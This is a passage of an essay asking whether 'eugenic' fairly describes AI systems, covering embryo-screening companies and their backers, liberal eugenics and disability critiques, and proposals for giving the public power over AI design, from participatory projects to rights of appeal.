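In the narrow sense, eugenics means influencing who has children, or which children they have, in order to improve a population. Virginia's sterilisation law fits this definition, but hardly any AI system does. Software that picks scholarship students may change their lives, but it doesn't directly affect who becomes a parent. If this is the only proper meaning, the claim that AI resembles eugenics fails.

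Critics can reply that the laws came from a way of thinking, and that people can think that way without passing laws. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences*, defines eugenic thinking as distinguishing between kinds of people by the desirable or undesirable traits they are likely to pass on. He includes immigration rules that keep out disabled people or particular races, because these also shape later generations. But his definition still requires heredity, so a manager who despises slow workers is not thinking eugenically in this sense unless he is also concerned about what their children would inherit.

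Wilson reports that about 70% of the traits named in American and Canadian sterilisation laws concerned cognitive ability or mental health, so Rua Williams is right that judging minds was central to eugenics. But people also judge minds in settings that have nothing to do with eugenics, such as chess clubs.

Lazarus (2026), a psychiatrist writing for other doctors, defines eugenic thinking as assigning different value to human lives, based on heritable traits, disability, race or some other supposed hierarchy of "fitness", and then turning those judgements into "regulated advantage or disadvantage". He considers private contempt to be bigotry, which becomes eugenic only when somebody writes it into science, law or policy and justifies it as rational, natural or good for the population. A government that limits immigration over economic worries is not acting eugenically, but one that says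 certain groups degrade the national stock comes close.

This is a usable test, but Lazarus does not stick to it. He discusses the American decision to recommend the hepatitis B vaccine only for newborns at higher risk, instead of for all newborns. He expects poorer families to suffer most, and argues that foreseeable harm matters whatever the officials intended. If unequal results were enough, though, almost any bad health policy would be eugenic. He may be right about the harm, and he says it is not equivalent to forced sterilisation. But nothing in his account shows that the officials ranked anyone's life, so the decision is not eugenic by his own definition.

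Williams's "metaeugenics" is broader still, because it requires no official or policy. Quinn quotes Williams calling it a "pernicious logic of self-loathing", which can lead people to believe that their own destruction is right. For example, a dyslexic student might run every message to her friends through a chatbot because she is ashamed of how she writes. She has accepted a low ranking of her own mind, even though nobody has forced her to and her situation has nothing to do with having children.

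That kind of shame is real, and chatbots may well add to it, but it is hard to tell when someone feels it. A deaf woman who wants an implant may have absorbed other people's contempt for deafness, or she may want to hear music. An observer who diagnoses metaeugenics no matter what she says is overruling a disabled person about her own life, which disability activists have objected to for decades. Metaeugenics is useful for people to look for in themselves, but much weaker as an accusation against a company.

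### Five things that made eugenics wrong

Instead of choosing one definition, it is more informative to list what was wrong with eugenics and check for each fault separately. Eugenicists

- ranked people by their supposed worth;
- treated traits such as poverty as fixed and inherited;
- used compulsion;
- sacrificed individuals to the population;
- left decisions to people who did not bear the cost.

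None of these faults is unique to eugenics, and compulsion is sometimes acceptable, as with taxes. Eugenics also does not require compulsion. If a government paid light-skinned couples to have more children, it would force nobody, but most people would still rightly call the policy eugenic. Ranking people by inherited worth seems closer to what makes a policy eugenic, while compulsion explains much of the damage eugenics has done.

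| Fault | Forced sterilisation | Embryo screening for predicted intelligence | Automated scoring of welfare claimants | A company's mission to benefit humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by supposed worth | Yes | Partly: parents rank embryos by one trait | No: officials rank applications by likely errors | No |
| Treating traits as fixed and inherited | Yes | Inherited, but only as a probability | No | No |
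| Compulsion | Yes | No, though parents may feel pressure | Yes | No, but nobody can opt out of the effects |
| Sacrifice of individuals to the population | Yes | No | Partly: some people face needless investigations | Not in itself |
| Decisions by people who do not bear the cost | Yes | Partly: parents bear some of it | Yes | Partly: executives share the dangers but get more of the gains |

The entries for welfare describe a system like Amsterdam's, but another welfare office could use its scores in a more harmful way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American judges and states have sometimes offered people probation or continued welfare payments on the condition that they use long-term contraception. If officials made that offer to claimants whom software scored as likely to have children who would also be poor, the scoring would be eugenic even in the narrow sense.

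A mission to benefit humanity has the least in common with sterilisation, because it includes everyone as a beneficiary instead of ranking people. The public has little say in it, a fault that "undemocratic" describes accurately. The mission would come closer to eugenics if a company used it to excuse harming people it considered less valuable, but critics would need to identify those people. Critics also can't measure how eugenic a project is by counting its faults in a column.

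### Where the literal meaning applies

Some of the people who fund AI also fund companies that help parents choose or change their children's genes, and "eugenic" may describe that work literally, not just as a metaphor.

In embryo screening, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and take a few cells from each embryo. A company reads the DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then decide which embryo to implant. Nucleus Genomics, which advertises with the words "have your best baby", says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Komando (2026) writes in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that the company uses AI to produce the scores.

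Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, parents would gain only about half of it, because without the test they would probably get an embryo near the middle. When ten values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the highest is on average 1.54s above the mean and 3.08s above the lowest. So s is 14.3 ÷ 3.08, or about 4.6 points, and

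average gain from choosing the highest of ten = 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 7 points.

This assumes the model's predictions are right. Herasight, a rival company, claims a gain of 6 to 9 points from its own test and has called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. Nucleus plans to appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

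More embryos would allow a larger gain. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who has defended liberal eugenics and now speaks for Herasight, considers it a priority to make eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells. By the same calculation, the best of a hundred embryos would be about 12 points above the average, so ten times as many embryos would less than double the gain.

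Peter Thiel, an early investor in AI, has backed Nucleus through his investment firm, Founders Fund. Preventive, a San Francisco company that wants to edit embryos' genes, has raised $30 million. Brian Armstrong, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says he invested in it, and Fortune (2025) names Sam Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, as another backer. The Independent's *Sam Altman and husband reportedly working to genetically engineer babies* names both Altman and Mulherin. A reporter who investigated the company said on the San Francisco radio station KQED that the money came from Altman's family office.

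The link to AI money is weaker for two other companies that Undark (2026) lists as having ambitions to edit embryos, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict", and she then started Origin Genomics. Tie once held a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young entrepreneurs $200,000 to leave or interrupt college, but that does not make Thiel an investor in her later companies.

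These companies also do different things. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Preventive says it wants to prevent hereditary disease, and that Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. The risks are serious, since a mistake could pass to the child's descendants, and most countries prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. But people can want to prevent a fatal illness without believing that clever people are better. Choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ is much closer to Galton's programme. Of the two AI investors, only Thiel has a reported link to a company that sells such predictions.

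The investments are also evidence about the investors, not their AI products. If Altman's family pays for research on embryos, nobody can infer from that how ChatGPT treats a disabled user.

### Leaving the choice to parents

Liberal eugenicists agree that forced sterilisation was wrong and say that modern genetic choice lacks the features that made it wrong. Parents decide instead of the state, they do it for their family's welfare, and they may disagree about what a good life is. The philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that an IQ of 160 is obviously better for a child than a more moderate one, because a very clever child may find it harder to make friends. Liberal eugenicists add that the science has improved, though bad science was not the main thing wrong with sterilising Carrie Buck.

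Some supporters of genetic choice want to drop the word "eugenics" along with the ideology. They think eugenicists went wrong by believing in a single list of good traits that society should spread as widely as possible. On this view, compulsion and contempt for whole groups follow easily once people accept such a list. Parents can have firm views about which traits are good and still agree that nobody should impose a list on everyone, just as a person can think some opinions are wise and others foolish without wanting the government to decide what people may say.

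This explains why the payments to light-skinned couples would be wrong even though nobody would be forced to accept them. It also correctly identifies Galton's mistake, which was to think that everyone except cranks would endorse his list. But parents can arrive at a single list without a government imposing it. If most of them choose height and high IQ because they fear their children will otherwise fall behind, the result may look much like that of a government programme. The parents may not even gain by it, because a tall boy stands out only if others are shorter. If every couple selects for height, they all pay for the test without giving their sons an advantage over each other.

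Companies have a reason to encourage that fear. Fechtel, in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses screening companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. The competition is also less fair because some families, as D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring*, are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Defenders expect prices to fall, as they have for many inventions, but fertility treatment is still expensive after several decades.

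The liberal position becomes less liberal when its defenders treat selection as a duty rather than a permission. Julian Savulescu argues that parents choosing between embryos have a moral obligation to pick the child with the best chance of the best life. He opposes legal compulsion, but he thinks the state might have good reason to encourage such choices through education and publicity, as it discourages smoking. Another philosopher, Elster, argues that parents should choose the child whose life will add the most value to the world as a whole. This standard brings back the population's interest, which liberal eugenics was supposed to leave out.

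It is also unclear whom selection benefits. Curing a sick girl makes her better off, but choosing embryo B over embryo A does not make B more intelligent, because B's genes stay the same, and A never becomes a child. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parents therefore cannot easily say they selected for IQ for their child's sake, though they can say that they wanted a clever child, or that the world is better with this child than with the other one. The philosopher Rebecca Bennett argues that an obligation to choose the "best" child therefore depends on giving disabled people a lower moral value.

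### The objection from disability

Not all disabled critics want to ban genetic tests, and many support the right to abortion. Their best-known argument, the expressivist objection, is about what people communicate by testing to avoid having a disabled child. Marsha Saxton puts the message as "It is better not to exist than to have a disability". Adrienne Asch distinguished a woman who does not want any child from one who wants a child but rejects this particular one because of a test result, letting a single trait stand for everything the child might become.

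Defenders reply that parents can wish to avoid a disability without thinking less of disabled people. A mother who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida does not insult anyone who has it. This argument works well for treatments, which leave the same child healthier, but less well for selection, where parents avoid the disability by having a different child. Still, a couple who have lost a child to Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, may want to avoid the same suffering again, and it would be cruel to accuse them of contempt for disabled people.

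Wilson points out that researchers have not adequately studied whether selective abortion changes people's attitudes to disability. Until they do, the expressivist objection is stronger as a description of how some disabled people feel about testing than as a prediction of how testing will affect them.

A more practical version of the critique avoids having to prove what a test implies. Between 80% and 90% of parents end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of certain disorders. The philosopher Chris Kaposy, who is pro-choice, thinks many do so because of misinformation and prejudice about conditions such as Down syndrome. He wants parents to hear how people with the condition live before they decide. That advice applies even more to IQ, since few couples can know what seven extra points would do for a child.

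The philosophers' treatment of race shows why disabled critics remain suspicious. A child with lighter skin may have an easier life in a racist society. Agar considers letting parents select for lighter skin but decides against it, because their choices would reinforce the racism. Critics ask why the same reasoning does not protect disabled people, whose lives are often hard because of badly designed buildings and other people's prejudice. Defenders answer that deafness, unlike skin colour, limits a person even in a just society. That difference is real, but parents cannot learn from it how much of a deaf child's difficulty would disappear if more people learned to sign.

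### When the word does harm

Most people associate "eugenics" with forced sterilisation and the Nazis. Someone who applies the word to a welfare algorithm may mean only that officials sort people unfairly, but listeners will hear an accusation of something close to murder. The officials will then answer that charge, which is easy to refute, and may never address the complaint about unfairness.

Nucleus's chief executive, Kian Sadeghi, told Fortune that his company's work "has nothing to do with eugenics" and that "everyone loses" when the public confuses eugenics with genetic medicine. He has a point about tests for fatal diseases, and companies can use an exaggerated charge as a reason to ignore a fair one. But he also said at the time that the company predicted nothing about future babies except hereditary disease, and it now advertises predictions of IQ.

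Scott Alexander's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* discusses the stigma attached to the word through a dialogue between two imaginary speakers, Adraste and Beroe, about voluntary schemes such as a sperm bank for talented donors. Adraste says that Galton also wanted voluntary measures, and that other people turned his ideas into forced sterilisation, so it is safer not to think about eugenics at all. Beroe replies that the same reasoning would rule out nearly every large idea, including Islam, because violent people have misused those too.

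Alexander then discusses Paul Ehrlich, the American biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968). Ehrlich regretted that India had not sterilised all men with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". After India declared an emergency in 1975, the World Bank made its help conditional on more sterilisations. Indian officials set quotas and withheld salaries, licences and free hospital treatment from people without a sterilisation certificate. Police picked up poor men at railway stations. About eight million people were sterilised in two years, and Alexander thinks well under half of them may have freely agreed. Ehrlich later won many of the main prizes in environmental science, while University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020.

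Beroe says that Adraste, to be consistent, must also condemn environmentalism. They end by agreeing that past atrocities can justify avoiding some actions that seem good. But Beroe adds that atrocities should rarely limit speech or belief, because people who cannot discuss an idea cannot discover that they are wrong about it. Alexander says he agrees with that last point.

It is a good reason not to use "eugenic" to end an argument, but a weaker reason to make eugenics respectable again. It is hard to encourage "talented" people to have more children without judging some humans better than others, whereas protecting whales requires no such judgment. Beroe's favourite success is Dor Yeshorim, which tests Ashkenazi Jews for dangerous mutations so that two carriers do not marry and have a fatally ill child. The programme does not need to rank anyone, so it shows that genetic screening can be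 humane but does little to improve the reputation of eugenics.

The Indian case also shows that checking only for eugenics can miss similar abuses, a problem Alexander does not discuss. Ehrlich wanted to reduce the population rather than improve its heredity, so the campaign was not eugenic in the narrow sense. It still used compulsion, sacrificed individuals to a goal for the population and left the decisions to people who would never be sterilised. Critics of AI run the same risk if they argue mainly about whether a system is eugenic, because a system can ruin lives without being eugenic.

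### What milder words leave out

Defenders of the word also argue, with good reason, that people who watch only for hatred will miss eugenics, because eugenicists seldom sounded like villains. Lazarus notes that they presented their laws as stewardship and prudence, and he expects eugenics to return as "optimization, efficiency, or prudence".

The usual alternatives can also mislead. "Bias" suggests an error that better data would correct. The word fits software that underestimates how ill Black patients are, but not an IQ requirement for voting, like the one Curtis Yarvin reportedly suggested, which would be just as objectionable with unbiased scores. "Paternalistic" would also be wrong, because a voting test would restrict people for the good of others rather than their own. "Inequality" describes the result but not the belief that the people at the bottom belong there.

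"Eugenic" does include that belief, along with the conviction that ranking people serves humanity. It is the natural word for selecting embryos by predicted intelligence, and the philosophers who defend such selection called their own view liberal eugenics. It also suits Yudkowsky's comparison of ordinary children to a "very crippled child".

For most AI systems, a critic can make the complaint more precise by naming who ranks whom, by what trait, and what happens to the people at the bottom. "This company rejects applicants who pause too long in a video interview, and many of them stammer" is a charge the company has to answer. If the company also argued that people who stammer are a burden and should not have children, "eugenic" would be the accurate word.

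## Proposals for sharing the decision

Even when critics describe a harm precisely, someone needs the authority to prevent it. Their proposals would give that authority to different people at different stages of AI development. Companies have also begun asking the public how AI should behave, but they keep the final decision.

| Proposal | Who would decide | At which step | With what power | Record so far |
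|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-scoped systems | Developers | Before designing anything | Declining to build systems without a defined use | Normal for single-purpose software, but leading AI companies build general models |
| Specific and varied goals | Researchers in many fields, with affected communities | When laboratories and funders set goals | Influence over money and computing power | No field-wide trial |
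| Participatory design | People the system would affect | Every step | Ideally, ending the project | Many projects never reach use |
| Community-run data | The people the data describe | Data collection | Choosing what to record and who may use it | Small local projects |
| Refusal and redesign | Anyone with a role in a system | Any step, even after release | Their own choices | Little measurement of results |
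| Company consultations | The company, after asking the public | When writing rules for a model's behaviour | Advice only | Some changes to the rules |

### Systems with a defined job

Gebru and Torres want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety" (quoted in Jaiswal), mainly because testers can check a program properly only if it has a defined task.

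A narrow scope makes failures easier to find, but it doesn't make the purpose a good one. Amsterdam could discover that its welfare model worked badly because the model had a single task. Software purported to recognise criminals by their faces is also well scoped. The proposal also leaves developers to choose the task.

Building only scoped systems would also deprive people of useful tools. General models now do many tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and people use them for jobs too small or unusual for anyone to write a dedicated program. A tenants' group with no programmer can ask a chatbot to sort ten years of repair records. If only scoped systems existed, the group would have to wait for a company or university to build one that could do the job. So a general model can give some power to people its developers never consulted, although the company can raise the price or withdraw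 the model at any time.

One compromise is to limit how a model is used instead of limiting the model itself. A hospital might test a general model on several thousand old discharge letters, approve it for drafting new ones and forbid staff to use it for diagnosis. That would keep much of the benefit of testing. It would not reduce the energy used in training, and the hospital's rule would not apply to a patient who asks the same model for a diagnosis at home.

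### More goals, and more people choosing them

A different proposal concerns what AI researchers aim for in the first place. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the pursuit of AGI aggravates six problems:

- researchers use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal;
- vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute;
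- judgements about what is valuable pass as technical decisions;
- luck and incentives select goals that have little merit, such as topping a popular benchmark;
- developers call a tool "general" and put off deciding what it is for;
- affected communities and other academic disciplines have no part in choosing the goals.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends stating goals specifically, pursuing many of them at once and letting more people help set them. In practice, laboratories and funders could spread computing power across different approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades while companies invested heavily in a rival approach. That is a good argument for variety, and it should appeal to supporters of AGI too.

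Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, perhaps with levels like those engineers use for self-driving cars. They concede that better definitions might ease some of the problems, but answer that having a single goal conflicts with having many, and that the term "AGI" attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. Improvements in models have weakened the point about hype but not the one about multiple goals, because even a successful project can take money from a better one.

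Their proposal is weaker on corporate power. They acknowledge that companies have an advantage in setting the field's goals because they own most of the computing power. Even if every university researcher renounced AGI, the companies could continue to pursue it. If the field does want one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is about as vague as OpenAI's mission. They add that democratic deliberation could settle what counts as a benefit, but they don't say who could make a company accept the answer.

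### Giving partners the power to stop

In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose letting the people a project affects judge whether it does any good. Their standard comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who measure progress by what people are able to do and be. By this standard, a project that raises a town's average income could still fail if it leaves disabled residents less able to work or get around.

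The developers would first identify every group the system might affect and invite at least one member of each to join as a partner or adviser. Before anyone chose a technical method, these people would say what they wanted to be able to do. The developers would compensate them, consult them at agreed points and finally check whether the system let people do what they had asked for. Community representatives could also end the project. Under that rule, Amsterdam's Participation Council could have stopped the welfare model in March 2022, 20 months before the city did.

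Choosing the representatives is difficult even for people who support the method. Some of the researchers helped organise two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, which identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. Their account lists health officials, non-profits, researchers and people from industry among the participants, but no patients.

The other difficulty is disagreement. Bondi and her co-authors reject a simple vote, because most of a town might favour a polluting factory that would ruin the lives of the few people living beside it. They prefer discussion aimed at finding decisions everyone can reasonably accept. Taiwan has used an online tool called Polis to look for points on which people with different opinions agree. Sometimes no such point exists, and the factory's neighbours then need the power to veto it, because otherwise the majority could build it despite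 their objections.

Voting has a further problem that has nothing to do with prejudice. Suppose three equally large groups rank three projects:

| Group | Favourite | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clinic | School | Road |
| B | School | Road | Clinic |
| C | Road | Clinic | School |

Suppose a town must choose between a clinic, a school and a road. Two of its three groups prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the road, and two prefer the road to the clinic. If the town votes on two projects and then votes between the winner and the remaining one, the project added last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions and avoid every problem of this kind. People who consult the public need to say who wrote the options as well as who voted.

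### What happened in fourteen projects

In 2023, Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people about such partnerships for *Come to us first* (2024). The interviewees came from non-profits, government bodies and international organisations, and had worked with AI teams on 14 projects in fields such as farming, public health and refugee aid. Only two of the projects had reached real-world use.

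Funders made many of the important decisions. One interviewee's organisation submitted several ideas to a technology company, which picked one that was not the organisation's priority and provided three months of help from a student team. The project produced a publication about the model, but nobody used the model. Another organisation measured grass at about a thousand points to train software that would judge grassland from satellite data, but the technical support stopped when the money ran out after a year. An interviewee who had worked on a platform for aid data said building what a donor wants can produce something that "never works in the field".

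The organisations contributed practical experience as well as data and local contacts. When a student team reported over 90% accuracy, a staff member at a government agency suspected overfitting, which happens when a program memorises its examples and then fails on new cases. The staff member had experience with real data that the students lacked.

Both projects that were put into use began with the organisation's own need. One is a chatbot that answers farmers' questions. The organisation insisted on staff training, so it could keep the chatbot running after its university partner left. The other helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. Its makers chose a simple linear regression over an expensive system that only specialists could run.

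Interviewees wanted more projects to start with researchers asking what an organisation needs before choosing a tool. The evidence that this helps is encouraging but limited. Organisations had initiated seven of the 14 projects, including the only two that succeeded. If it made no difference who initiated a project, the chance of both successes falling in that group would still be 7/14 × 6/13, or about 23%. Some projects were also unfinished.

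The sample has other limits. Lin and colleagues contacted 50 organisations, of which 14 responded. They searched only in English and only for projects with some publicity, which may have been more successful than most. They interviewed the organisations' staff but not the farmers or refugees, who might also have had complaints about the staff. Many interviewees were content with what they had learned from a project that was never deployed, so deployment is not the only possible measure of success.

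### Data that communities run themselves

Anita Say Chan wants communities to have more control from the moment someone collects data. She calls this "data pluralism" in *The Coalitional Lives of Data Pluralism* (Chan, 2025), a chapter of her book. According to New Books Network's *Anita Say Chan, Predatory Data*, half the book is about small community-led projects, past and present.

Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, whose work also shaped Lin's study, describe a similar example in *Unicorns, Janitors, Ninjas, Wizards, and Rock Stars*. The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project maps San Francisco's eviction crisis collaboratively. A tenants' map can record which landlords evict people, which helps different people than a landlord's database that might record which tenants paid late, even though both may be equally accurate.

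Control of data also gives a community something to bargain with. One of Lin's interviewees worked for an organisation in New Zealand that holds language data from Indigenous communities. University researchers wanted the data and could not get it elsewhere. But owning the data did not pay for engineers, and the organisation considered naming a university as leader of a joint grant application because universities usually won the money. The partnership led to publications rather than a model that the communities used.

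*Data Feminism*, by D'Ignazio and Klein, accepts that a participatory archive grows more slowly than one that gathers data indiscriminately, but predicts that its data will be better. That is plausible for a map of evictions, because tenants know things that officials do not, but less plausible for a language model, which needs far more text than any neighbourhood can write. Powerful members of a community may also decide that some neighbours' evictions are not worth recording.

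### Refusing and rewriting

Rua Williams distrusts invitations to take part. "You invite me to sit, but it is still your table," Williams says in *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, repeating a complaint common among disability advocates. A blind tester who can comment on a product but not change its purpose is in this position.

Williams's "Just AI Toolkit" is for people with a role in an AI system, whether or not anyone consults them. They may be users, clients, builders, executives, researchers, reporters or "governors". Quinn lists its four stages as specify, observe, assess and rewrite. For example, a recruiter might specify which program her company uses to score video interviews and what it is for. She could then observe what happens to applicants who stammer, assess whether the program should exist, and try to rewrite the hiring rules or refuse to use the scores.

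An employee can start using the toolkit immediately without anybody's permission, but her employer can replace her. Refusal works better when the person refusing has something the developers need. One of Lin's interviewees, who manages data about refugees, tells companies that want to test products on refugees not to make contact until asked. The companies have to take notice because they need the data.

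Refusal can also deprive people of help. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026), in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, explore refusing AI but recognise that chatbots may spare disabled and neurodivergent people some draining tasks, such as outlining an essay or planning when to finish it. They object that the technology has spread largely without meaningful public input. A dyslexic student could share this objection and still want to keep using her chatbot.

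Williams does not reject every technical fix either. When AI makes up for something society ought to provide, such as enough doctors, Williams wants it to make the shortage more visible and encourage people to end it. A clinic could do this by publishing how many patients used a chatbot because no doctor was free. Managers would probably prefer not to, because the number would embarrass them, but that embarrassment might also push them to address the shortage.

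### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used the Polis platform to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half the ideas in the public's "constitution" overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained an experimental model on it, which performed about as well as a comparable model and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The company did not adopt the whole document for its products, but in 2024 its Claude 3 models used one principle from the exercise, which encouraged respect for disability rights. So a majority does not always overlook disabled people, but here Anthropic decided which of the majority's ideas to use.

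OpenAI has gathered opinions several times. A Taiwanese government transcript published by PDIS mentions that 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an early online forum. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes later pilot studies with about as many people.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot requests each and ranked four possible answers to every request. A language model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing answers in pairs, random rankings would have agreed half the time, so 80% would be less impressive than it sounds. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic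 material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and an AI program turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included new guidelines on political content. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules. More recently, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company said it was investing in exercises like this one "to help keep humanity in control".

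The exercise influenced the rules, and OpenAI published the data so that others could check its conclusions. But the company chose the questions, wrote or generated the answers, interpreted the rankings and decided what to change. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, or whether OpenAI should build AGI. All participants had to read English. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits, including doubts about whether such an automated process is legitimate.

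Even a perfectly representative sample can outvote a minority. About 1% of adults stammer, so a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. If all ten rejected a rule for voice assistants that everyone else liked, it would still have 99% approval. Williams, quoted in AI Skeptics Reading Group's *Disabling Intelligences, reflections* (2026), objects more broadly that while there is an "other", aligning AI with people's values can only legitimise that person's suffering. This goes too far, because a majority can value protecting people unlike itself, as Anthropic's participants did, but people who stammer should not have to depend on the majority's values for protection.

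Timing also limits these exercises, because a company that asks how its chatbot should discuss politics has already decided to build the chatbot. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats ethical AI as a matter of power, belief and timing as well as technical design.

### What rights add to votes

Elected legislatures passed America's sterilisation laws, so more public participation would not necessarily have prevented them. Voting could help, as it did in 1913 when Oregon's voters rejected sterilisation. But Carrie Buck's protection from sterilisation should not have depended on whether most Virginians supported her.

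A right would have protected Carrie Buck by requiring the state to justify operating on her, and she would have needed to convince a court instead of a majority. In *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, the Supreme Court accepted the state's justification. Fifteen years later, in *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, it struck down a law that let the state sterilise people with three convictions for certain serious crimes. The law covered theft but exempted embezzlement, and the Court held that this violated the right to equal treatment. Politicians would have won few votes by defending Jack Skinner, who had stolen chickens and committed armed robbery.

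The two cases show that how well a right protects people depends on who enforces it. Buck's lawyer favoured sterilisation. Amsterdam's Participation Council said the welfare experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, but had no power to act on that judgement. In both cases, someone needed to be able to take the objection to a body independent of the project that could stop it.

Rights are less useful for choosing what to build. A court cannot easily order a company to invent better speech recognition for people who stammer, so those people still need public money, votes and a place in the design team. Groups also cannot each have a veto over everything, because one group's mild dislike could then prevent deaf people from getting automatic captions. The case for a veto is much stronger when a system will be used on people who cannot avoid it, such as refugees or prisoners.

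Even then, the rights people get have to fit the situation. If welfare applicants could refuse every check, dishonest applicants would refuse them all. But an applicant could have the right to know that software had selected her for investigation, to see the reasons, and to appeal to someone outside the welfare office who could overrule it.
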